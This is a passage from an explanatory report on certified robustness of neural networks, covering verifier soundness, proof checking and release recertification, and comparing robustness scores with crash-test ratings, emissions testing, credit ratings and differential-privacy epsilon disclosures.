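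Preparing the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about eight milliseconds. Murray's version cut the CIFAR-10 preparation to about 20 seconds, but it runs as unverified Python. He proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop both the proofs and the Python. Rocq checks every step of a proof no matter who wrote it, but it does not check the Python. Murray audited that code and compared some of its results with those of the verified program.

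The verified certifier handles only fully connected networks with ReLU units and no constant terms. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, while unverified programs had reached 78.1% at the same radius with more advanced networks. A buyer who insisted on verified code would exclude those networks. The certifier also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, which is why it issued the false certificates that Murray found even though its code was provably correct.

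### Proofs that another program can check

Most verifiers are too complicated for anyone to prove correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls direct verification of a mature verifier close to infeasible. A verifier can instead write out its proof for a much simpler program to check.

Such a proof splits the problem into cases and derives a contradiction in each. For the two-unit network at ε = 0.2, an adversarial example would need a margin of zero or less, which contradicts the lower bound in each case. The checker only has to confirm these contradictions, regardless of how the verifier found them.

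*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format, which an independent program can check. More than 99% of the proofs passed. The verifier gave one unsound result, and its proof marked the steps that could have caused the error. The checker uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than the verifier, but nobody has formally proved it correct. According to the paper, the only formally verified checker for such proofs works on small networks.

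*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker built into Marabou itself uses rounded arithmetic, so "independently checked" does not always mean checked with exact arithmetic. PICID's proofs omit the step in which the verifier first simplifies the network and the property, so a bug there could produce a valid proof about the wrong problem.

Writing out proofs takes memory and time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that verifiers also have to switch off some optimisations because the proof format doesn't support them. The method for shortening proofs in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Under a fixed time limit, a vendor that supplies proofs may therefore certify fewer inputs than one that doesn't. A buyer who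 wants proofs could allow more time, or rank only bids that include them.

### Certifying each release

None of these methods shows that the vendor shipped the network it certified. To show that, the vendor has to certify the exact version it delivers and recertify after each update. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. The customer can then compute the fingerprint of the delivered file and check that it matches.

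The fingerprint doesn't cover the preprocessing, the number format or the machine. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, though they don't offer such a verifier. If a product always performs its additions in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order and account for the rounding at each step. Vendors may have to give up some speed to keep the order fixed, and customers would have to run the product on approved hardware.

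Recertification can be slow with a complete verifier. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 in the 2026 competition benchmark, the undecided images alone would take one computer more than seven days. A vendor that updates its product weekly would need several computers, or could certify a random sample for each release and the full test set once or twice a year. The sample would give a less precise score but still reveal a large drop.

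A customer without access to the weights can still check for a switched network by running 500 test inputs through the delivered product and comparing the results with those of the certified version, which an outside evaluator could keep. If the two versions give different answers on 1% of inputs, this test has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one difference.

The customer should compare the class scores as well as the answers. The fine-tuned two-unit network gave the same answer as the certified one, but its margin was 0.5 instead of 0.6. Rounding can cause small differences, so the contract would have to set a tolerance. The customer would also have to run the comparison on the machines it uses every day, because a network could match the certified version in a laboratory and behave differently elsewhere.

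## Crash tests, emissions limits and credit ratings

Crash test results, official emissions figures and credit ratings have influenced sales for decades, while certified robustness scores have no such history yet. The history of the older measures shows how sellers respond when a number affects their income, what they neglect, and how other people find out.

### Cars with one strong side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US car insurers, has rated new cars since 1995. It designs its own tests based on research into which crashes kill and injure the most people. Carmakers want good results because the best cars receive an award that helps sell them.

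In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the driver's-side quarter of its width, as if its front corner had struck a tree. The impact misses the car's main front structure. Engineers measure how far the wreckage pushes into the driver's space, the likely injuries to a dummy, and how well the belt and airbags control its movement. They rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. At first, about 10% of the cars earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

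By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of the vehicles earned a good rating afterwards. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Model | Do the two sides look alike under the covers? | Intrusion compared with the driver's side | Provisional passenger-side rating |
|---|---|---|---|
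| Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Similar | Good |
| Buick Encore | Yes | Almost identical | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Yes | Slightly more | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Much more | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | No | 10 inches more | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Yes | Much more | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | No | 13 inches more | Poor |

Four of the seven were clearly weaker on the passenger's side. The RAV4's door opened during the crash, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. An inspection would not have revealed the weakness in the Forester or the CX-5. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material only on the driver's side. The Encore missed a good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

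IIHS also ran its older moderate-overlap test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and countries with right-hand-drive cars run the moderate-overlap test on that side, whereas no other organisation ran the small-overlap test at all. So the RAV4's passenger side was weak only in the type of crash that nobody had tested there. This is only one car, but general indifference to passengers would not explain why it did well in one test and poorly in the other.

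IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. The carmakers were therefore not simply exploiting a loophole. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in its small overlap crash test in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first round had a structure rated marginal or poor (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings (Safe Home Alabama, *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*). By 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

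### Untested versions and untested seats

Ford's 2015 F-150 pickup had a similar gap between two versions. IIHS normally tests the best-selling version, which was the crew cab, and rated it good in its small-overlap crash test. People then asked about the extended cab, so IIHS (2015) tested that too. The steering column moved back nearly eight inches towards the dummy, and IIHS rated the truck marginal. Ford had added parts to the front frame of the crew cab but not the extended cab.

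Extended cabs made up 43% of pickups from the 2013 model year. The US government's crash tests didn't show the difference either, since all versions of the F-150 received five stars for front and side protection. Ford reinforced the extended cab too for the next model year, according to Consumer Reports' *Ford F-150 tops latest pickup truck crash tests*. A software vendor that sells one model in several sizes could likewise certify the most popular size and let customers assume that the others match it.

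For decades the moderate-overlap test used a single dummy, in the driver's seat. Carmakers improved seat belts and crumple zones until people in the front were much more likely to survive. Michigan Public's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026) reports that the risk of death was eventually 46% higher in the back seat than in the front. This gap could open simply because the back seat improved more slowly, even if it never became more dangerous. The score therefore drew effort towards the front without necessarily reducing anyone's protection, unlike in the strictest version of the multitask model.

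IIHS put a small dummy in the back seat in 2022 and made the test stricter in 2024. The Hyundai Sonata received the lowest rating in 2023, entirely because of its back seat. Hyundai then fitted rear belts that tighten at the start of a crash and loosen slightly a moment later, and improved the car's side structure. The 2025 model received the highest rating.

### Whether better ratings reduce injuries

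Despite these gaps, cars with better ratings do protect people better. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, IIHS compared driver deaths in US frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. Drivers of vehicles with a good small-overlap rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. The reduction was 11% for an acceptable rating and 5% for a marginal one, though the last figure was not statistically significant. The researchers adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and other factors.

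The 12% figure understates the benefit in small-overlap crashes, because US crash records don't identify them and the researchers had to count all frontal crashes. When the test began, small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate-overlap ratings. If they also caused a quarter of the deaths in poorly rated cars, and the whole benefit came from preventing those deaths, small-overlap deaths would have fallen by 48%. The last step, from acceptable to good, added very little measurable safety, although it may have mattered a lot for carmakers' advertising.

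IIHS has an interest in showing that its ratings work, but Swedish data on a different rating show a similar pattern. Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, gives cars up to five stars. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed about 202,000 two-car crashes reported to the Swedish police. The risk of death was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, give or take 16 percentage points, and the risk of permanent impairment was 42% lower. Five-star cars may also be newer and better in ways the stars don't measure.

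An earlier comparison, *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, found cars with three or four stars about 30% safer than cars with two stars or none. It found no significant difference for minor injuries, and noted that the relationship may be weaker for individual models. A buyer choosing between two cars may therefore learn less from the stars than the averages suggest. A car's size, its engine power and the driver's behaviour also affect the risk, according to IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines*.

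IIHS has kept its ratings useful by changing the tests. For example, it introduced a side test with 82% more crash energy after research showed that people were still dying in more severe side crashes (IIHS, 2025). It stopped rating children's booster seats in 2024 because most of those on sale had the top rating. IIHS decides on such changes by studying who still dies or gets hurt in crashes, so it doesn't rely on test scores to find out what the tests miss.

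### Laboratory and road emissions

European carmakers measure a new model's carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions in a laboratory, under conditions set by regulation. Governments use the results to decide whether each manufacturer meets its CO₂ target, and often to set taxes and subsidies. Unlike an IIHS rating, the official figure comes from a test that the manufacturer arranges and pays for.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has for many years compared these figures with fuel use on the road. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that, under the old test procedure, average road emissions exceeded the official value by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016.

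The gap between official and real-world fuel consumption can grow without fraud. A system that switches off the engine when the car is stationary saves more fuel in a test with long stops than on an open road. If a manufacturer invests in such systems, the official figure improves faster than the customer's fuel bill.

In 2017, the European Union began replacing the procedure with one that better represents ordinary driving. The gap fell to about 8% for cars registered in 2018, then began to grow again. In drivers' fuel records, it was 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023. Meters in about eight million cars show a larger gap, which rose from 18% to 19% over the same period. The two sources cover different drivers, but both show an increase.

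The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on either a battery or an engine. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value on the road, mainly because the official formula overestimates the share of distance they drive on electricity. Plug-in hybrids made up 9% of new cars in Europe in 2025, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026).

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 160 grams of CO₂ per kilometre with its engine running and none on battery power. If the formula assumes that drivers use the battery for 85% of the distance, the official value is 0.15 × 160 = 24 grams. If they use it for only 25%, the car emits 0.75 × 160 = 120 grams, five times as much. The error comes entirely from the assumption about how people drive, so testing the engine again would not reveal it.

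Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that road emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated road emissions by 1%, so nearly all the reduction on the road came from people buying electric cars.

Regulators can now track the gap between laboratory and road emissions. New cars with combustion engines have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and 58 manufacturers and 22 countries collected readings in 2024, according to the European Environment Agency. Díaz and colleagues want regulators to lower a manufacturer's target if its gap grows. If the target is 100 grams and the gap is 10%, cars that meet the target emit 110 grams on the road. If the gap grows to 15%, a target of about 96 grams would bring road emissions back to 110. The manufacturer would then gain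 nothing from a reduction that appears only in the laboratory.

Targets based on past scores can also reward a bad result. When Europe changed its emissions test procedure, the campaign group Transport & Environment warned that carmakers would test each car both ways. They could aim for a low value in the old test, which counted towards the current target, and a high value in the new one, which would set the starting point for later targets. The group's *Ending the cheating and collusion* estimated that an extra 10 grams in the new test would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. A buyer who required vendors to improve their certified accuracy by five points a year would give them the same reason to start with a low score.

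### Volkswagen's defeat device

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software.

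Repeating the official laboratory test would not have revealed the fraud, because the cars kept their emissions low whenever they detected that they were being tested. The scandal began with work for the ICCT (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and found emissions far higher than in the laboratory.

Europe has since required road tests for air pollutants. In 2017, the ICCT called for a similar limit on how far CO₂ emissions on the road may exceed the official value, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). It cited the United States, where independent testers had long checked cars on the road and the gap between road and official emissions had grown much less than in Europe. This supports road testing but doesn't isolate its effect, because the two systems also had different laboratory procedures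 and taxes.

### Designs just above the line

A threshold gives a manufacturer a reason to improve a product up to that point and no further. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, for example, charges $1,000 for a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing for one rated at 22.5. Fuel economy labels round to whole numbers, so customers also see 22.5 as 23. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) presents strong evidence that carmakers adjusted their ratings to land just on the better side of such thresholds.

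Raising a car's fuel economy from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves someone who drives 10,000 miles a year about two gallons of fuel annually, but it can save the manufacturer $1,000 in tax on each car. The improvement may be real, but engineers could perhaps have saved more fuel by working on a model that was far from a threshold.

A tender that required a certified accuracy of 60% would probably attract many bids just above that score. Because training runs vary, a vendor whose network scores 59.7% might reach 60% just by retraining it a few times. That is a small problem if the buyer wanted 60% and gets it. A buyer who wants more could pay in proportion to the score over a limited range, say from 55% to 65%, so that a tenth of a point never decides the whole contract. An unusual number of bids just over a pass mark would be a sign that vendors had tuned for it.

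### Credit ratings computed from a model

Of these cases, credit ratings are the most like a certified score, because a mathematical model produces much of the result and few buyers can check it. A rating expresses how likely a borrower is to repay. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), given at a Senate hearing on the rating agencies, states that investments with the highest rating, AAA, had historically lost less than 0.05%, and those rated BBB less than 1%.

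Before 2008, Wall Street banks used credit ratings to sell complicated investments built from home loans. A bank collected thousands of mortgages in a pool and sold the right to the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, so they lost money only after many borrowers had defaulted. Those in the lower tranches took the early losses in return for more interest.

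The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks bought them from many different pools, combined them, and cut the result into new tranches. This product is called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Most of a CDO typically received an AAA rating, even when everything in it was rated far lower. FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter from the US inquiry into the financial crisis, explains that banks and rating agencies expected a large benefit from diversification because they believed that if one security failed, the next was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

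A hypothetical pool of ten equal bonds, each with a 10% chance of paying nothing, shows how much depends on that belief. The top tranche is half the pool, so its investors lose money only if at least six bonds fail. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of that is about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,800.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump. Each bond has a 55% chance of failing in a slump and a 5% chance otherwise. Its overall chance of failing is still 10%, because 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. But the chance that at least six bonds fail together is now about 5%, which makes the top tranche more than 300 times as risky as before.

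Ordinary years provide little evidence about which version is true, since neither would usually produce six failures. The agencies also had little data on the newer kinds of high-risk mortgage. When house prices fell, borrowers across the country defaulted together. By 2010 the agencies had downgraded 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities from 2006, and 91% of those from 2007, to "junk" (below investment grade).

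### Who paid, and who had to buy

The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict. The revenue of the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007. One analyst at Standard & Poor's (S&P) complained in an email that a new model was months late because staff had to "massage" the figures for riskier kinds of mortgage so that the company would keep its share of the market.

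Regulation made a high rating valuable even to investors who doubted it. US rules tied a bank's required capital to the ratings of its investments, and barred some pension funds from buying anything below investment grade. An AAA rating therefore saved a bank money whether or not the security was safe. A law that accepted any robustness certificate as proof of adequate cybersecurity would create similar demand, since customers would want the certificate for its legal effect and care less about the certified radius.

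Banks could also prepare for the test. CDO designers had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. If the model assigned two bonds the same risk, a designer had a reason to choose the one that paid more interest. But a bond usually pays more because investors think it is riskier. By repeatedly choosing such bonds, a designer could fill a CDO with risks that the model underestimated, without breaking any rule.

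### Adjustments and later downgrades

The agencies did not always follow their models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data from one of the three large agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compares the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. The agency raised the share in 84% of cases and added 12.1 percentage points on average.

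The agency added the most where the model supported the smallest AAA share. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest modelled share, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the deal, and the agency raised this to 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest modelled share, the figure was 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. The additions therefore made very different products look more alike.

Griffin and Tang tested whether the additions reflected good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager running the CDO or an insurer guaranteeing part of it, and found that these reasons did not account for them. The CDOs with large additions also suffered more downgrades than the others, although they should have held up equally well if the agency had been using sound judgement.

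The agency also relaxed its standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its limit for AA, the next rating down. In the version published in 2012, Griffin and Tang conclude that the AAA tranches had, on average, only the protection expected of a BBB rating. In an earlier version, they estimated the difference in value at about $86 billion for the whole sample.

These results don't show anyone's motive. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found no evidence that the company lowered its standards to please issuers. An agency can also reach generous conclusions without being told to, if analysts who resist those conclusions lose the argument more often than analysts who support them.

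Issuers may have shopped around for the most generous agency. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and calls this suggestive evidence of shopping. Its published version, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), traces 64% of all downgrades of such products in 2007 and 2008 to securities backed by home loans. But AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P later defaulted more often than those rated by only one of the two, which shopping alone would not explain. The agencies also tended to adjust their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, so a second rating gives little protection if both agencies want the same issuer's business.

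Reforms to credit ratings came late and left the main conflict of interest in place, since issuers still paid for their ratings. In July 2006 S&P changed its mortgage model to require a 40% larger cushion against losses for BBB subprime securities, but did not apply the change to securities it had already rated. It later adopted a rule to retest existing securities within a year of changing a model. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that a Senate panel then proposed that the SEC rank the rating agencies by the accuracy of their past ratings.

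### How the cases compare with certified robustness

| | Crash tests | Emissions and fuel economy | Credit ratings | Certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test conditions | Some carmakers strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. | Official emissions fell faster than road emissions. | Banks could try out a CDO on the agency's software. | A vendor can train for one norm and radius and neglect other changes. |
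| Thresholds | Nearly every car reached the top rating, so the test no longer separated them. | Carmakers tuned ratings to land just past tax and label thresholds. | Banks needed an AAA rating for most of a CDO. | Bids may gather just above a pass mark. |
| Choice of rater | IIHS chooses the cars and insurers pay. | The carmaker arranges and pays for the official test. | The issuer pays and can go to another agency. | A vendor may choose the verifier and the evaluator. |
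| Model assumptions | One speed and a few dummies represent many crashes. | The formula overestimates electric driving. | The model underestimated how often mortgages fail together. | The threat model may leave out the attacks that matter. |
| Repair | IIHS studies deaths and changes its tests. | Testers measure cars on the road, and meters record fuel use. | Agencies retest after a change of model. | Buyers can revise the threat model and test outside it. |

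Certificates have one advantage over crash tests, because they cover every case in a defined set. A crash test samples one case, at one speed and one angle, and engineers have to assume that similar crashes would go similarly. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an l∞ radius of 2/255 usually allows each value to take five levels, from two steps darker to two steps brighter. That gives 5³⁰⁷² possible images, and a sound proof rules out a wrong answer on all of them. Toyota strengthened the tested side of the RAV4 and left the other side weaker, but a developer can't do the same within a certified set because the proof covers all of it.

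This advantage applies only within each set. The test images are themselves a sample, as the seven SUVs were, and a vendor can inflate its score by tuning its network on them. The evaluator can prevent this by using images the vendor has never seen, much as the researchers in West Virginia tested the cars outside the laboratory.

The credit models failed in a way that a deterministic certificate can't. An analyst could apply the formula correctly and still get the wrong probability, because the result depended on how house prices would behave. A sound proof of stability doesn't depend on a forecast, although a buyer who relies on it has to assume that attackers will stay within the threat model. If an evaluator has to produce a valid proof for each additional image, it also can't quietly add 12 points to a certified accuracy, as the agency did with its AAA shares.

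Gaps in a robustness certificate do more harm than gaps in a crash test, because an attacker can aim for whatever the certificate leaves out. Drivers don't choose which side of the car hits a tree, so a car with one strong side still protects people in many crashes.

The gaps in a certified score may also take longer to discover. IIHS could count deaths in the back seat, European regulators could read fuel meters, and investors eventually saw borrowers default. But a successful adversarial attack may look like an ordinary wrong answer or leave no record at all. A buyer who wants the same kind of correction would have to keep the inputs on which the system failed, have them checked for tampering, and use the findings to revise the threat model before the next tender.

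## The privacy parameter epsilon as a selling point

Differential privacy is a closer precedent for certified robustness than any of these ratings, because it also gives companies a number backed by a mathematical proof to advertise. It limits how much anyone can learn about one person from statistics or a trained model based on many people's data. Apple has promoted its use of the method since 2016, and Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau use it too.

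### What epsilon limits

The protection comes from random noise. A program M takes a dataset, adds noise and publishes a result. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible results. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including or removing one person's data can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, unlike a certified radius, where a larger value means stronger protection.

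Because ε is an exponent, its scale is easy to misjudge. Raising ε from 1 to 8 raises e^ε from about 2.7 to about 2,981. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a customer has a certain illness. After seeing a result with ε = 1, the insurer can be at most 2.7% sure, but with ε = 8 it could be as much as 96.8% sure.

A phone can protect a yes-or-no answer by reversing it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 it reverses 27% of answers, and at ε = 8 only about one in 3,000.

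### Choices behind the number

The privacy unit is whatever the two datasets differ by, such as everything about a person, one day of a person's activity or a single event. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines records published epsilon values with their units in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*.

| Data release | ε | What that ε protects |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's query service for marketers | 0.15 | A user, against one query. An analyst's monthly limit allows a total of 34.9. |
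| LinkedIn's reports on who is hiring | 4.8 | One job change in one report. Each change appears in three reports, for a total of 14.4. |
| Google's mobility data for researchers | 0.66 | Whether a user travelled between two particular areas in one week |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017 to early 2023 | 1 | 30 page views in one day |
| Wikipedia page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | All of a user's page views in one day |
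| Microsoft's US broadband data | 0.2 | A user |

Under the older Wikipedia rule, someone who opened 300 pages in a day had a guarantee of only ε = 10. Google's researchers did not originally state their privacy unit, so readers could have assumed that ε = 0.66 covered everything about a user. They published a clarification after other researchers pointed out the omission.

For certified robustness, the threat model plays the same role as the privacy unit. Suppose one vendor certifies an l2 radius of 0.5 for each frame of a video, and another certifies 0.5 for a whole clip of 30 frames. Both could advertise a "certified radius of 0.5", but if an attacker spreads the change evenly across the clip, the second certificate covers only about 0.09 per frame.

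Repeated releases also weaken privacy. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining releases, their ε values add up. A company that allows ε = 2 per day allows up to 60 over 30 days, and a bound of e^60 is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy in practice.

Converting between units doesn't always settle which system is better. Desfontaines compares a system with ε = 0.2 per user per day to one with ε = 3 per user per month. The first protects a single day better, but under basic composition its guarantee for a 30-day month is ε = 6, which is weaker than the second system's 3.

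A company can improve its published figure by calculating the total more cleverly. Suppose it makes 100 releases at ε = 0.1 each. Basic composition gives a total of 10. A more advanced theorem gives 5.85, if the company accepts a failure probability of one in 100,000, although the noise is exactly the same. A larger certification budget likewise lets a vendor prove more about an unchanged network. (A privacy budget is something else: the total ε that a company allows itself to spend.)

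The failure probability is called δ (delta), and many deployments use the weaker condition

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A program that published each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, would satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy even with ε = 0. With a million people and δ = 0.00001, it would expose ten of them on average. Adding ordinary noise doesn't expose full records this way, but a buyer who sees only ε can't rule it out. Buyers likewise need to know the error rate α when they evaluate a robustness score from randomized smoothing.

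### Apple's undisclosed values

Apple announced its differential privacy system in June 2016 without publishing ε. Researchers spent six months working out the values from the software and reported them in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017). Each item that a device sent had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, within the range researchers usually used, but the system allowed many items a day.

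For the four uses Apple had announced, the daily limits were two new words at an epsilon of 2 each, ten links into apps at 1 each, one emoji at 1 and one search hint at 1, for a total of 16. The link feature didn't seem to work on Macs, so the actual limit there was 6. On iPhones it was 14, because the version examined allowed only one new word a day.

Apple renewed the privacy allowance daily and carried over any unused part, so the total had no upper limit. It also doubled the allowance for new words between two versions of macOS. A test version of iOS 11 raised the daily total by at least another 29. Customers had no published figure that showed either change.

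Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what a daily ε of 14 could mean. Suppose a phone reports every day whether its owner has a one-in-a-million medical condition. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, a single report could make an analyst about 50% sure that the owner has it, and a second could make the analyst almost certain.

Apple disputed the totals. It told Wired that data collection was voluntary, that the researchers should not have added up values for different kinds of data, and that sensitive data had more protection than they acknowledged. Apple said it did not link these kinds of data or build profiles of individuals, and that it discarded IP addresses. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, replied that differential privacy is supposed to protect people even if the company collecting the data behaves badly, and that Apple could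 change its other safeguards without telling anyone.

Apple's safeguards may well have made the practical risk much smaller than an epsilon of 14 implies. But the theorem doesn't cover them, so Apple could not count them as part of a mathematical guarantee. Similarly, a vendor that certifies a tiny radius and relies on an unproved filter to stop larger attacks has to advertise the filter separately, even if it works.

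### What Apple has disclosed since

Apple published *Learning with Privacy at Scale* in December 2017, about three months after the study. The article gives ε = 4 per event for emoji and for websites that use too much power or memory. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* adds daily limits for each feature. Adding these up as Tang and colleagues did gives a total ε of 38 per day. Desfontaines lists higher values for two features, possibly from another version of the document, which would bring the total to 54.

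Even these documents leave the amount of noise unclear. To report an emoji, a phone makes a row of values with one position marked, then randomly flips each value with a probability that the research article gives as 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1) and the overview gives as 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 4, the phone would flip 12% of the values under the first formula and 1.8% under the second. Choosing a different emoji changes two positions in the row, so the actual ε under the second formula would be 8. The overview's formula may be a simplification for general readers, but the discrepancy shows why a buyer needs the exact definition along with the number. It also means nobody can compare Apple's published values directly with those in the 2017 study.

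Later disclosures were less complete. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*, about choosing photos of popular places, accounts for the privacy loss from each set of statistics separately and leaves the total across several sets for future work. In a post about Apple Intelligence, its AI features, Apple offers "a mathematical guarantee" that it won't discover unique or rare prompts, but gives no ε. Similarly, a vendor could advertise "certified robustness" without giving a radius.

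### Testing the stated epsilon

A privacy audit tests whether a program leaks more than its stated ε allows. The auditor runs the program many times, sometimes with a particular person's data and sometimes without it, and tries to tell from the output which kind of run it was. Let t be the share of runs with the person's data that the auditor identifies correctly, and f the share of runs without it that the auditor wrongly identifies as containing it. Differential privacy requires

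t ≤ e^ε × f + δ

If t is 20%, f is 1% and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, so a program that claims ε = 1 has failed the audit. Auditors use confidence intervals for both rates to allow for luck. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), which used an audit to show that an algorithm was flawed, points out that one lucky correct guess with no false alarms would otherwise seem to prove that ε is infinite.

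Like an attack on a robustness certificate, an audit can refute a privacy guarantee but can't confirm it.

One published method for training models privately failed because it did two steps in the wrong order. During private training, the program should limit each example's influence to a fixed size C, then average over a batch of B examples and add noise. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) explains that the faulty method divided by B before applying the limit. One example could then change the average by up to C instead of C/B, so with a batch of 256, its influence could be up to 256 times what the noise was meant to hide.

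*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested audits on a similar mistake in a program that claimed ε = 1.27, and every audit method caught it. A smaller error, adding too little noise, was harder to detect. The paper's best method detected the violation once the true ε reached 1.57, but some others missed it even at 2.17. A clean audit therefore means little unless the auditor states the smallest violation the test could have detected.

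Mistakes are common in the software libraries that companies build on. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations that affected their guarantees. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets, replaying the noisy results from the first run during the second. If anything that shouldn't depend on private data differs between the runs, the program has leaked information. The tool also checks whether one person's data can change a figure by more than the limit used to set the noise. In the paper's example, a program doubles a count but adds only enough noise for the original count, so its real ε is twice the stated one.

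The researchers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be others. Because they examined code rather than data that companies had released, the results don't show how many people lost privacy.

A company can also get ε wrong on paper. A project that shared energy data for the company OhmConnect reported ε = 0.843. According to Desfontaines, the project used a random sample of 12.4% of the data, which improves privacy, but simply multiplied the original 6.8 by 0.124. The correct formula is

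ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1))

which gives 4.72. Someone relying on the published figure would have thought that one person's data could make a result at most 2.3 times as likely, when the real limit was about 112 times. As with verifier bugs, the seller has little reason to go looking for an error that flatters the product.

### A public register

In *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, proposed an Epsilon Registry with Kohli and Mulligan. It would be a public record of how organisations use the method, so that companies could learn from each other's choices and outsiders could question those choices.

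Progress has been slow. Desfontaines started his list in 2021, and the privacy company Oblivious and OpenDP, an open-source project at Harvard, launched a prototype register in September 2025. That month, Altman, Ayalde and colleagues proposed in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that NIST should host it. Gary Howarth of NIST gave a target launch date of about August 2026 in *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), but there is no known confirmation that NIST has launched it. Under the plan, editors would check that entries are complete but would not judge the quality of the deployments.

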